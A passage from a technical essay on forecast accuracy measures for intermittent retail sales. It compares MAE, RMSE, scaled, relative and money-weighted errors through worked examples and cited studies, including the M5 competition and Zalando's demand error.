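| Probability 0.5, one unit | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.256 | 0.263 | 0.500 |
| Probability 0.2, varying size | 1.23 | 1.26 | 0.77 | 6.83 | 7.10 | 7.36 |
| Probability 0.5, varying size | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.94 | 15.60 | 16.02 | 18.97 |
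| Streaks | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.245 | 0.499 |

MAE puts the zero forecast first in three of the five patterns. MSE never does, but in the third pattern this depends on the smoothing constant. With a constant above about 0.16, such as 0.2 or 0.3, exponential smoothing would have had a higher MSE than the zero forecast. The mean-based MAE and MSE rank SBA first, exponential smoothing second and the zero forecast last in all five patterns.

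Prestwich and colleagues treat this ranking as an axiom and call a measure unreliable if it gives a different ranking. They justify the axiom by noting that Croston-type methods have stayed popular for decades, and they accept that other researchers may disagree. Because they assume the ranking, their results cannot be evidence that SBA is the best method.

Mean-based scores can mislead, as the pattern with streaks shows. Exponential smoothing had a lower MSE than SBA there because it reacts to streaks, which help to predict the next period. The mean-based scores penalise this because they compare every forecast with the long-run mean of 0.5. A forecaster who knew the process would predict 0.7 after a sale and 0.3 after a period without one. These forecasts have an MSE of 0.21, against 0.25 for always predicting 0.5, but their mean-based MSE is 0.04, against 0 for the constant forecast. To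 avoid this, the evaluator has to compare each forecast with the mean for that period given everything known beforehand.

With that mean, the expected mean-based MSE equals the expected ordinary MSE minus the variance $\sigma^2$. The two measures then rank methods the same way, but differences are easier to see in the mean-based MSE. In the first pattern, the MSE of exponential smoothing is only 4% higher than that of SBA, while its mean-based MSE is five times that of SBA.

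In real data the mean is unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate it, which is also what the forecasting methods are trying to do. Prestwich and colleagues ran into this problem with 24 months of demand for 8,727 spare parts from an Irish inventory company. The mean-based measures often ranked exponential smoothing above SBA, because average demand had changed greatly between the two years. The researchers then discarded every part whose average had more than tripled or fallen by more than two thirds, which left 2,202 parts.

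Even for these parts, the scores depended on whether they estimated the mean with the average of all 24 months or a straight trend line. The best mean-based RMSE for SBA, relative to that of the naive forecast, was 0.093 with the average and 0.191 with the trend. Doszyń objects that if the mean comes from past sales, actual sales in the test period no longer affect the score.

Comparing forecasts with the average demand to date may be more useful for fitting a method than for judging it. Kourentzes (2014), in *On Intermittent Demand Model Optimisation and Selection*, used 3,000 series for car parts and chose smoothing constants that kept the forecasts close to that average. On later months, methods fitted this way did slightly but significantly better than methods fitted by ordinary squared or absolute errors, which often led to very high smoothing constants. The test used actual demand,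 so it did not depend on an estimated mean. The running average reacts slowly, so this approach suits products with fairly stable demand.

### Practical remedies

Kolassa recommends that anyone who has to report MAE, WAPE or MASE **also report bias**. The zero forecast has a bias equal to average sales, which is hard to overlook. Some evaluators combine the two numbers. The VN1 competition of 2024, which Nicolas Vandeput describes in the forecasting journal *Foresight* (2025), asked participants to predict 13 weeks of sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location. Their score was the MAE plus the absolute value of the bias, both as percentages of sales. In the Poisson example, this gives 200% for the zero forecast and 121% for a forecast of the mean.

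For a constant forecast on a single series, the expected sum of MAE and absolute bias is always lowest at the mean. If the forecast is below the mean, raising it one unit towards the mean reduces the absolute bias by one unit and can increase the MAE by at most one unit. This result depends on weighting the two equally. If bias counts only half as much as MAE, a forecast of zero still scores best on any series with more than 75% zeros. If a company adds up the bias over all products, forecasts that are too high for fast sellers can offset the bias from zero forecasts for slow ones.

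Bias is also hard to measure in a short test. In the Poisson example, expected sales over four weeks are 14 units with a standard deviation of 3.7, so even a forecast of the true mean will often look biased. *Error measures* describes a common check, the tracking signal, which divides the sum of the errors by the MAE and treats values that stay beyond ±4 as evidence of bias. For the zero forecast, this ratio always equals the number of periods once there has been a sale, so the check will flag that forecast after five periods no matter how often the product sells.

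**Using squared errors.** RMSE, or RMSSE for several products, needs no extra data and targets the mean. Lokad objects that a few exceptional sales can decide the result. Short tests are unreliable even without exceptional sales. For the product that sells one unit with a probability of 0.1 each day, the zero forecast has a lower RMSE than the true mean whenever a 28-day test contains at most one sale, which happens in 22% of such tests.

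Scoring totals over a longer window can stop the zero forecast from scoring best. Over a week, the product that sells 0.5 units a day has mean sales of 3.5 and a median of 3. A forecast of 3.5 has an MAE of 1.51, against 3.5 for the zero forecast. Lokad used weekly totals for sparse series for years, and monthly ones for the sparsest, but later described this as "essentially cheating". A weekly score does not show whether a method put the sales on the right days, which matters to a shop that orders daily. A 28-day test also gives only four weekly totals. The most useful window is often the time between placing an order and receiving it, because the stock has to last that long.

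Another option, called "periods in stock", keeps the days separate but scores the running total of the errors. Suppose a store receives the forecast quantity each day. The measure adds up the days that units are left over and subtracts the days that they are missing. If one unit sells on day 5 of a ten-day test, the zero forecast leaves a customer waiting for six days and scores −6, while a forecast of 0.1 a day scores −0.5. But if the unit sells on day 10, the zero forecast does better, scoring −1 against 4.5 for the forecast of 0.1. Kourentzes also notes that the zero forecast can still score best on this measure when a series is very sparse.

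**Scoring the whole predictive distribution.** In *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting* (2016), Kolassa argues that point forecasts are not enough for planning stock. The talk from the same year compares a Poisson distribution with a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more variation. Both have a median of 0 and a mean of 0.4, so both lead to a point forecast of 0 under MAE and 0.4 under RMSE. But the probability of selling more than three units is 0.08% under the Poisson and 2.6% under the negative binomial, a large difference for a shop deciding how much stock to keep in reserve.

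To test such forecasts, Kolassa converts each sales figure into a number between 0 and 1. The number is drawn at random between the forecast probability of selling fewer units than were actually sold and the forecast probability of selling that many or fewer. If the forecast is a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5, a day without sales becomes a number between 0 and 0.61, and a day with one sale becomes a number between 0.61 and 0.91. If the forecasts are right, the numbers will be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecast that gave zero sales a probability of 1 would fail the test if even one unit sold.

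Kolassa applied the test to 1,000 daily series from each of two European retailers. Poisson forecasts did badly because actual sales varied more than a Poisson distribution allows. Negative binomial forecasts that accounted for price, trend, weekday and Christmas did about as well as using past sales on the same weekday. All the methods underestimated the probability of high sales.

An even spread does not prove that a forecast is informative. A forecast based only on past sales on the same weekday can pass the test even though it ignores tomorrow's promotion. Kolassa suggests proper scoring rules as an alternative, which also reward forecasts for being more precise. They give each forecast distribution a penalty, and the expected penalty is lowest for the true distribution. Both approaches require methods that produce probabilities, whereas Croston's original method gives only an average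 rate. Kolassa also warns that when sales are very low, it is hard to detect a wrong assumption about how sales in one period depend on those in earlier periods.

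## Large misses, and averaging errors over many products

With squared errors, each further unit of a miss costs more than the one before. In a miss of 10 units, the first unit adds 1 to the squared error and the tenth adds 100 − 81 = 19. With absolute errors, every unit adds 1. Here are three sets of ten errors, each with a total absolute error of 10:

| Errors | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Ten errors of 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
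| One of 5, one of −5 and eight zeros | 1 | 2.24 |
| One of 10 and nine zeros | 1 | 3.16 |

The first and last rows are the two extremes. For any $n$ errors,

$$\text{MAE} \le \text{RMSE} \le \sqrt{n}\;\text{MAE} .$$

The lower limit follows from an identity in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (Brassington, 2017), a study of ocean forecasts:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \operatorname{Var}(|e|) .$$

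A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only when all the errors are the same size. The upper limit on the RMSE comes from squaring the sum of the absolute errors, which gives every squared error plus cross products that are zero or positive. The squared errors therefore add up to at most $(n \cdot \text{MAE})^2$, and they reach that total only when a single error makes up the whole sum. If the errors have no bias, at least two of them must differ from zero, and the upper limit falls to $\sqrt{n/2}$ times the MAE, as in the second row.

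RMSE cannot be lower than MAE for the same set of errors, which provides a quick check on published results. *When Error Metrics Contradict* (2026) points to a paper in a leading AI journal that reported an RMSE of 0.15 and an MAE of 1.26 for the same model and dataset.

### What the ratio of RMSE to MAE shows

The ratio of RMSE to MAE shows how unequal the errors are. It is about 1.25 for normally distributed errors and 1.41 for errors that follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The ten-day example at the start, with its one sale of 12 units, had a ratio of 1.89. *Root mean square error or mean absolute error? Use their ratio as well* (Karunasingha, 2022) recommends the ratio as a third statistic, based on derivations for errors symmetric around zero.

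Errors on sparse sales series are rarely symmetric, so a high ratio of RMSE to MAE need not mean that anything unusual happened. For a product that sells one unit with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise none, the ratio is 1.67 for a forecast of the true mean and 3.16 for a forecast of zero. An analyst who sees a high ratio should therefore check the largest errors before blaming outliers. The maximum possible ratio also rises with the number of errors, from 2 for four weekly errors to 5.3 for 28 daily errors.

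### The dispute over which average to report

Climate and earth scientists have argued about MAE and RMSE for two decades. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, call RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error because it depends on the average size of the errors, the variation in their sizes, and the square root of their number. They made up sets of four errors that all had an MAE of 2.0 but had RMSEs from 2.0 to 4.0. The RMSE is 4.0 only when one error is 8 and the other three are zero.

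Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017), in the magazine *Eos*, went further and asked scientists to stop reporting RMSE as an average error. They point out that RMSE can rise while MAE falls, and that nobody can interpret an RMSE properly without the MAE and the number of errors. MSE conveniently splits into squared bias and the variance of the errors. Robeson and Willmott (2023), in *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*, offer a similar split for MAE.

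Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, reply that the sets of four errors show only that the two measures differ. Sets with the same RMSE would have different MAEs. They also simulated normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48 in five samples of four errors and from 1.00 to 1.05 in five samples of 100. With 100,000 errors, it was always 1.00. So although the upper limit on RMSE grows with the square root of $n$, RMSE itself does not keep growing as a test gets longer if the errors are normal. Willmott and Matsuura's objection is stronger when the errors have heavy tails, because a longer test is then more likely to include an extreme error.

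Chai and Draxler's main argument for RMSE is that it equals the standard deviation of the errors when they are unbiased and normally distributed, and so describes their whole distribution. They don't consider RMSE superior in general and advise using several measures.

Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, calls the choice between the two a false dichotomy and ties it to the distribution of the errors. The likelihood of a model is the probability that it gives to the data actually observed. If the errors are independent and all follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, or the same Laplace distribution with width $b$, the logarithm of the likelihood is

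$$\log L_{\text{normal}} = -n\log\sigma - \frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2 ,$$

$$\log L_{\text{Laplace}} = -n\log(2b) - \frac{1}{b}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|e_t| .$$

The forecasts affect only the last term of each formula. So if errors are normal, the most likely model is the one with the lowest RMSE, and if they follow a Laplace distribution, it is the one with the lowest MAE. Hodson adds that when the evidence clearly favours one distribution, reporting both measures is unnecessary and can confuse readers.

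The ratio of RMSE to MAE can show which of the two distributions fits better. With the best-fitting widths, $\sigma = \text{RMSE}$ for the normal and $b = \text{MAE}$ for the Laplace, the normal distribution has the higher likelihood when the ratio is below $\sqrt{2 \times 2.718/\pi} \approx 1.32$, and the Laplace does when it is above.

For sales, this rule can lead a company to the wrong measure. Both distributions are symmetric, so the rule ignores the gap between the mean and the median. On a sparse series the ratio is usually well above 1.32, which points to MAE even if the company needs the mean. Hodson accepts that MAE suits only symmetric errors. He describes a likelihood for rivers that sometimes run dry, which models the zeros separately from the positive values. The equivalent for sales is to score the whole predictive distribution. A company that needs a single number should choose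 its target before it considers the shape of the errors.

### Why squared errors give noisier rankings

A test covers a limited number of periods, so part of the difference between two methods is luck. The uncertainty of an MSE depends on the fourth powers of the errors, while that of an MAE depends on their squares. With 100 independent normal errors, the standard error is about 7.1% of the RMSE and 7.6% of the MAE, so RMSE is slightly more precise. With Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, MAE is more precise, at 10.0% compared with 11.2% for RMSE. If the tails are heavier still, the variance of the squared errors can be infinite, and the usual formula for the standard error of an RMSE then fails.

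According to Hodson, Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that squared errors are the best choice for normally distributed data. But Fisher let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that, in his experience, absolute errors often work better because real observations usually include some outliers.

A single bulk order can have the same effect in a sales test. Suppose method A misses by 2 units in each of 51 weeks of the year and method B misses by 3. In the remaining week, one customer buys most of the 60 units sold. A had forecast 8 and B had forecast 13, though neither method had any information about the order.

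| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, 52 weeks | 2.96 | 3.85 |
| RMSE, 52 weeks | 7.48 | 7.16 |
| RMSE without the bulk order | 2.00 | 3.00 |

B has the lower RMSE because its forecast happened to be five units higher in one week. That week adds 495 more to A's total squared error than to B's, and the other 51 weeks add only 255 more to B's.

Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, compared error measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series. They concluded that RMSE is too unreliable for comparing accuracy across series, although it had been the most popular choice in a survey of 145 forecasting experts. Chai and Draxler, by contrast, see an advantage in RMSE because it usually shows larger differences between models. Those differences are useful only if they would appear again in another test, and when errors have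 heavy tails they often would not.

However, noise alone is a poor reason to switch to MAE when sales are skewed. MAE gives a steadier ranking of forecasts, but it ranks them by how close they are to the median. If the company needs to forecast the mean, it does better to keep squared errors and test over more periods.

### Promotions, bulk orders, data faults and stock-outs

Whether an extreme sales figure should influence the score depends on how it arose. Hewamalage and colleagues say the choice depends on business needs, since some companies want forecasts that capture outliers and others want forecasts that ignore them. Forecasters cannot leave this decision to an automatic filter, because a day with 353 sales, like the one in Hobor and colleagues' data, could be a successful promotion or a typing error.

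A promotion peak is the best case for extra weight. The retailer knew the date in advance, so a good method could have predicted the peak, and a large miss leaves shelves empty or storerooms full. Squaring is only one way to add weight. In a competition to forecast Walmart's store sales, the organisers used absolute errors but multiplied those in holiday weeks by five:

$$\text{WMAE} = \frac{\sum_{t} w_t\,|e_t|}{\sum_{t} w_t}, \qquad w_t = 5 \text{ in holiday weeks and } 1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

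The weight depends on whether the week is a holiday week, not on the size of the miss, so a miss caused by an unexplained bulk order in an ordinary week gets no extra weight. The best forecast for a holiday week is still the median of that week's possible sales, because the factor of five applies equally to every possible outcome.

The clearest case for removing a large miss is a mistake in the data. If a clerk records sales of 12 as 120, a correct forecast of 12 gets a squared error of 11,664, while a bad method that forecast 50 gets only 4,900. The evaluator should correct the figure or leave the period out for all methods.

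Bulk orders are harder to handle because the right treatment depends on whether the shop knows about them in advance. If the customer announces the order, the shop can plan for it separately and remove it from both the history and the test. If bulk orders arrive without warning and the shop wants to fill them from stock, they belong in the data because they are part of average demand. In the ten-day example, removing the day with 12 sales lowers the mean from 1.5 units a day to 0.33. An evaluator who removed that day would reward forecasts that are far too low for a shop that has to serve that customer too.

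Chai and Draxler think discarding errors that are several orders of magnitude larger than the rest may be justifiable, especially in small samples. With sales data, it is safer to use the order records to decide which periods to exclude, before looking at any forecasts. If the evaluator instead drops the periods where each method's errors are largest, the evaluation can leave out a method's worst failures.

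A stock-out can produce a large error for a forecast that was right. If eight customers each want one unit of a product but the shop has only three, recorded sales are 3, so a forecast of 8 gets a squared error of 25 and a forecast of 3 gets zero. A company with stock records can leave out all days with stock-outs, but products tend to run out when demand is high, so the remaining days understate demand and favour low forecasts. It can instead use the records to estimate what it would have sold with enough stock, for example from sales earlier in the day, although the score then depends on the quality of the estimate. A company without stock records can't use either method.

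### Pooling errors in units

A company with thousands of products usually wants one score for each forecasting method. The simplest approach is to pool the errors in units and compute one MAE or RMSE. Suppose a week's forecasts for 100 products miss by 100 units on one fast seller and by 2 units on each of the other 99.

| Change to the forecasts | Pooled MAE | Pooled RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 10.20 |
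| Miss on the fast seller falls from 100 to 98 | 2.96 | 10.00 |
| Misses on the other 99 fall from 2 to 1 | 1.99 | 10.05 |

The fast seller accounts for 34% of the total absolute error and 96% of the total squared error. Cutting its error by 2% lowers the pooled RMSE more than halving the errors on all the other products would.

This happened in the M-Competition of 1982, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. The economist Arnold Zellner judged a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. According to Armstrong and Collopy, Chris Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that just five of the series dominated the ranking. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, likewise traced good results on MSE to a small number of series with large values.

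It can be reasonable for high-volume products to dominate the average. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a business may care most about its high-volume series, and that retail sales have a meaningful scale that an evaluator need not remove. But squaring the errors gives fast sellers even more weight than their share of the units.

### Scaled errors on nearly flat series

Scaled errors make fast and slow sellers roughly comparable, but they can become huge when the benchmark forecast used in the divisor was almost perfect. Take a product that sold 10 units every week for a year, except for one week in the middle with 11. The naive forecast was wrong twice in 51 weeks, by one unit each time, so its past MAE is 2/51 ≈ 0.039. A new forecast that misses by 2 units has a MASE of 51. If 50 other products have a MASE of 0.8, this one product raises the average to 1.78.

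RMSSE is less extreme here, at 10.1, because the past RMSE of the benchmark is 0.198. If all past values are equal, both measures are undefined. A very slow seller, such as a product that sold one unit in 100 days, has a tiny divisor, so a promotion that sells dozens will produce a very large scaled error.

An evaluator can set a minimum divisor, but the result then depends on an arbitrary threshold. A single WAPE across all products avoids small divisors, but it equals the pooled MAE divided by a constant, so the fast sellers dominate again.

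### The geometric mean of relative errors

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, object to the averaging of scaled errors even when no divisor is small. They show that MASE is an average of ratios. If product $i$ has $n_i$ forecast errors and $r_i$ is the MAE of the forecast divided by the MAE of the benchmark, then

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i} .$$

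Suppose a method's MAE is half the benchmark's on one product and double the benchmark's on another. Dividing the method's MAE by the benchmark's gives ratios of 0.5 and 2, and their average of 1.25 suggests that the benchmark is better. If the evaluator instead divides the benchmark's MAE by the method's, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the same average now suggests that the method is better.

Their alternative is the geometric mean, in which a halving and a doubling cancel out:

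$$\text{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_i r_i^{\,n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i}, \qquad \sqrt{0.5 \times 2} = 1 .$$

A value of 0.90 means that the method lowers MAE by 10% on average compared with the benchmark. Swapping the method and the benchmark gives the reciprocal, so the choice of benchmark never changes how the methods rank.

They applied it to a European manufacturer of household and personal care products to test whether managers' adjustments improved the company's statistical forecasts. The managers had adjusted 4,779 of 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products.

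| Measure, for all adjusted forecasts | Statistical forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute percentage error, most extreme 2% removed | 34.5% | 37.2% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| MAE divided by mean sales, averaged over products | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same, most extreme 5% removed | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The adjustments look harmful on two of the six measures and helpful on the other four. Removing a few extreme products reversed the result for MAE divided by mean sales. Upward adjustments left MASE unchanged at 0.97 but improved AvgRelMAE by 4%. Downward adjustments improved AvgRelMAE by 29%.

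Davydenko and Fildes are right that an average of ratios cannot fairly show which of two methods is typically better, but the geometric mean does not measure total error. If the benchmark MAE is 10 units for both products, the method with ratios of 0.5 and 2 has MAEs of 5 and 20. The total rises from 20 to 25, the same 25% increase that the ordinary average shows. If the benchmark MAEs are instead 20 and 10, the method's are 10 and 20, and the total is unchanged, which matches the geometric mean of 1. A company that pays for every unit of error needs the total, while the geometric mean is more useful to a researcher who wants to know how a method performs on a typical product.

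The geometric mean also gives great weight to near-perfect results. A method that doubles the benchmark's MAE on nine products but cuts it to a thousandth on the tenth has an AvgRelMAE of 0.935, which looks like an improvement. If its MAE on any product is exactly zero, the whole score is zero, however bad the other forecasts are. This is a real risk with slow sellers, because a forecast of zero is perfect for any product that does not sell during the test. Davydenko and Fildes recommend AvgRelMAE for intermittent demand as long as every MAE is above zero, and suggest removing the most extreme 5% of products at each end. Only 4% of the monthly figures in the manufacturer's data were zeros, so their results do not show how well AvgRelMAE works on sparse series. Like MAE, AvgRelMAE rewards forecasts of the median. Davydenko and Fildes allow MSE in place of MAE, but this removes the bias toward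 the median only if the test covers enough periods per product.

### The short-horizon trap

A company that wants to avoid MAE's bias towards zero might compute an RMSE for each product and average the results. If the test covers only one period, the bias remains. The RMSE of a single error is $\sqrt{e^2} = |e|$, so the average of the per-product RMSEs is exactly the MAE.

With a few periods the problem is smaller but still present. Suppose that every product sells one unit with a probability of 0.3 in each period and otherwise nothing. In a two-period test, 49% of the products sell nothing, 42% sell one unit and 9% sell two. The zero forecast has an RMSE of 0, 0.707 and 1 in these three cases, and a forecast of the true mean, 0.3, has an RMSE of 0.3, 0.539 and 0.7. The averages are

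$$0.42 \times 0.707 + 0.09 \times 1 = 0.387 ,$$

$$0.49 \times 0.3 + 0.42 \times 0.539 + 0.09 \times 0.7 = 0.436 .$$

The zero forecast scores better, although the evaluator used squared errors and the other forecast is the true mean.

| Periods in the test | Zero forecast | True mean, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.443 |
| 4 | 0.466 | 0.447 |
| Pooled over many products, any number | 0.548 | 0.458 |

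This happens because the evaluator takes the root for each product before averaging. The root shrinks large squared errors more than small ones, so the products that happened to sell count for less. The zero forecast then gains more from its perfect scores on products without sales than it loses on the others. If the evaluator averages all the squared errors first and takes one root at the end, the true mean scores best however long the test is, provided there are enough products.

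Slower sellers need longer tests. When the probability of a sale is 0.1 per period, the zero forecast has the lower average per-product RMSE until the test has about 18 periods. When the probability is 0.05, the zero forecast still scores better over 28 days, at 0.189 against 0.196 for the true mean. The M5 competition used a 28-day test and took a square root for each series, so RMSSE was biased towards zero forecasts for the slowest products, although weighting by dollar sales limited their influence.

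Scaling does not remove the trap, because it divides both forecasts' scores for each product by the same number. The geometric mean makes it worse, since a logarithm shrinks large errors even more than a root does. Davydenko and Fildes found that the resulting bias was negligible with more than four errors per product, but sparse series need many more.

To keep the mean as the target, an evaluator can average the squared scaled errors over all periods and products and take the square root last. Each product's errors then have a fixed weight, which does not change the best forecast for that product. However, products with tiny divisors have even more influence than before, because the scaled errors stay squared. The squared scaled error for the nearly flat product above is 102, so the evaluator has to check for such products before comparing methods.

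## Ways to express a forecast error in money

Products that sell the most units dominate pooled errors in units, while scaled errors give a product that earns €50 a year the same weight as one that earns €50,000. Many companies therefore include prices in the score. "Error in money" can mean several different measures, and their results on the same forecasts can differ by a factor of twenty.

*Measuring forecasting accuracy on a product portfolio*, a book chapter from the publisher Manning, uses the example of a company that sells nails, hammers and anvils and misses by 500, 50 and 2 pieces. With assumed prices and sales, the week might look like this:

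| | Nails | Hammers | Anvils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €0.05 | €15 | €400 |
| Actual sales | 5,000 | 200 | 4 |
| Forecast | 4,500 | 250 | 2 |
| Error in units | 500 | −50 | 2 |
| Error times price | €25 | −€750 | €800 |
| Past MAE of the naive forecast, in units | 1,000 | 40 | 1 |
| Scaled error | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Share of sales value | 5% | 62% | 33% |

### Four measures

The average money error multiplies each product's absolute error by its price $p_i$ and averages over the $N$ products:

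$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,|e_i| = \frac{25+750+800}{3} = €525 .$$

Dividing the sum of €1,575 by total sales value, €4,850, gives a value-weighted WAPE of 32%. Chockalingam (2023), in *Forecast Accuracy and Inventory Strategies*, a set of slides for demand planners, gives this formula with either list price or standard cost as the weight. *Error measures* adds profit margin as a third option. The choice matters when margins differ. If two products both sell for €10 but one costs €2 and the other €8, a one-unit error counts equally for both when weighted by price but four times as much for the second when weighted by cost.

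A revenue-weighted score starts from a scale-free score $s_i$ for each product, such as its MASE or RMSSE, and averages these scores with each product's share of sales value as its weight. With $R_i$ for the sales value of product $i$ in some reference period,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}\, s_i = 0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.62 \times 1.25 + 0.33 \times 2 \approx 1.46 .$$

The result is a pure number. It means that the errors were, on a revenue-weighted average, 46% larger than the past errors of the naive forecast, and it cannot be converted into euros without going back to the individual products. There is one exception. If $s_i$ is the product's own WAPE and the revenue shares come from the same period, the sales in the weight cancel the sales in the divisor:

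$$\sum_i \frac{p_i y_i}{\sum_j p_j y_j} \cdot \frac{|e_i|}{y_i} = \frac{\sum_i p_i |e_i|}{\sum_j p_j y_j} .$$

This is the value-weighted WAPE again. MASE and RMSSE divide by past errors instead of sales, so nothing cancels.

The error in total sales value compares actual revenue with forecast revenue for all products together:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i y_i - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \hat{y}_i = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i e_i = 25 - 750 + 800 = €75 .$$

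The company forecast revenue of €4,775 and took in €4,850. The forecast was only 1.5% too low, even though the company had expected to sell 25% more hammers than it did and half as many anvils.

The cost of error is the money that a company loses because it based a decision on a wrong forecast. Let $a(\hat{y})$ be the decision that follows from the forecast, such as an order, and $C(a, y)$ the cost of that decision when demand turns out to be $y$. Then

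$$\text{cost of error} = C\big(a(\hat{y}),\, y\big) - C\big(a(y),\, y\big) .$$

Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, gives an example in which the cost of a forecast error differs sharply from the error times the price. A shop sells 3 units in a week, has none in stock and can order only in packs of 8. It would order one pack whether the forecast was 4, 6 or exactly right, so the error costs nothing in either case. At a price of €10, the money errors would be €10 and €30.

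### How misses offset each other in a total

Planners often check the total in units, which can hide large errors on single products. Chockalingam calls this check "arithmetic accuracy" and illustrates the problem with two products. One sells 25 units against a forecast of 75, and the other sells 75 against a forecast of 25. Each forecast is off by 50 units, but the total of 100 is exactly right.

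A forecast can be right about total units and wrong about total revenue. Suppose a company sells 50 fewer units of a €2 product than forecast and 50 more of a €10 product. The total in units is correct, but revenue is €800 instead of the forecast €400. Over-forecasts and under-forecasts cancel in money only if they are worth the same amount, so a company that needs a revenue budget has to check the total in money as well as in units.

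Whether the misses on many products offset each other depends on how they are related. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, split the expected squared error of a total into the products' own squared errors and the covariances between them. The same split works with prices:

$$\Big(\sum_i p_i e_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 e_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} p_i p_j\, e_i e_j .$$

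For the nails, hammers and anvils, this gives 5,625 = 1,203,125 − 1,197,500. The negative second term comes almost entirely from the hammers and anvils, whose forecast errors had opposite signs.

In a large product range, even weak correlation between the errors can greatly increase the error in the total. Suppose 10,000 products have unbiased forecasts, and each product's money error has a standard deviation of €100. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is €10,000. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, because the weather or a holiday affects the whole shop, the standard deviation of the total is about €316,000.

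Ma and Fildes tested five models of unit sales on five 28-day periods of the M5 data. One model was always the best for single products in single stores, but for total sales it came first in one period and last in the next. They attribute this to changing correlations between the errors, which the model's training ignored. The error in total sales value is therefore useful for judging a revenue budget, but of little use for judging whether the forecasts for individual products are good enough to order from.

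### What fixed prices change

Multiplying a product's forecast errors by a price fixed in advance does not change its best forecast, just as the fivefold weight on holiday weeks did not. Gneiting states the general rule that multiplying any loss by a positive constant does not change the best forecast. The best forecast is therefore still the median under absolute error and the mean under squared error.

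Weighting absolute errors by price still favours a forecast of zero for products that sell on fewer than half of days. Suppose a shop sells one €500 coffee machine on 40% of days and none on the others. Forecasting zero gives an expected money error of €200 a day, forecasting the mean of 0.4 gives €240, and forecasting one gives €300. The price multiplies the penalties for forecasting too little and too much by the same factor, so it does not change which forecast has the lowest error.

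Prices matter when one choice affects several products, for example when a company picks a single method for its whole range or trains one model on all its series. Suppose it forecasts 100 units a week for each of two products. The first costs €1 and sells 110 units on average, and the second costs €10 and sells 100. If the company can correct each forecast separately, it should add 10 units to the first and none to the second, whatever the weights. If it has to add the same number $z$ to both, the best correction under squared error depends on the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$:

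$$z = \frac{10\,w_1}{w_1 + w_2} .$$

Equal weights give a correction of 5 units. Weighting by price (1 and 10) gives a correction of 0.9 units, which leaves the forecast for the expensive product nearly right and the forecast for the cheap product about 9 units too low.

### Price squared or price once

A company that wants an RMSE in money will usually multiply each error by its price and then square the result. This also squares the price:

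$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i e_i)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2\, e_i^2} .$$

When errors in money are squared, a miss of one unit adds 40,000 to the sum for a €200 item and 0.25 for a €0.50 item. The €200 item costs 400 times as much, but each unit missed counts 160,000 times as much. For the most expensive and cheapest air-force spare parts, the ratio of these weights would be about 2.7 trillion. In the example with the common correction, the weights become 1 and 100, and the best correction falls to 0.1 units.

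This weighting gives single misses of equal value the same weight. A single miss of 400 cheap items is worth €200 and adds 40,000 to the sum of squared errors, the same as a miss of one expensive item. But 400 separate misses of one cheap item add only 100 in total, although they are also worth €200. The average money error treats all three cases alike. A money RMSE therefore suits a company for which one large loss is worse than many small ones with the same total. For other companies, its drawback is that a few expensive products can determine the result of the comparison.

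An evaluator can reduce their influence by squaring the unit error first and multiplying by the price once:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, e_i^2 .$$

The best forecast for each product is still its mean, and the €200 item now counts 400 times as much as the €0.50 item for a miss of one unit. However, the result is in euros times units, which has no natural meaning. It also weights large misses oddly. A miss of one unit of the €200 item counts as much as a single miss of 20 units of the €0.50 item, which are worth only €10 in total.

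| Score for each miss | Ratio of the penalties for missing one unit | Cheap items in a single miss that count as much as one expensive item |
|---|---|---|
| Price × absolute error | 400 | 400 |
| (Price × error)² | 160,000 | 400 |
| Price × squared error | 400 | 20 |

The fashion retailer Zalando uses the last of these. Kunz, Birr and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning based Forecasting*, define its "demand error" for articles $i$ and weeks $t$ as

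$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i,t} b_i\,(\hat{y}_{it} - y_{it})^2}{\sum_{i,t} b_i\, y_{it}^2}} ,$$

where $b_i$ is the "black price", the recommended retail price before any discount. The price appears once, outside the square. The divisor removes the awkward units and makes weeks with different articles comparable.

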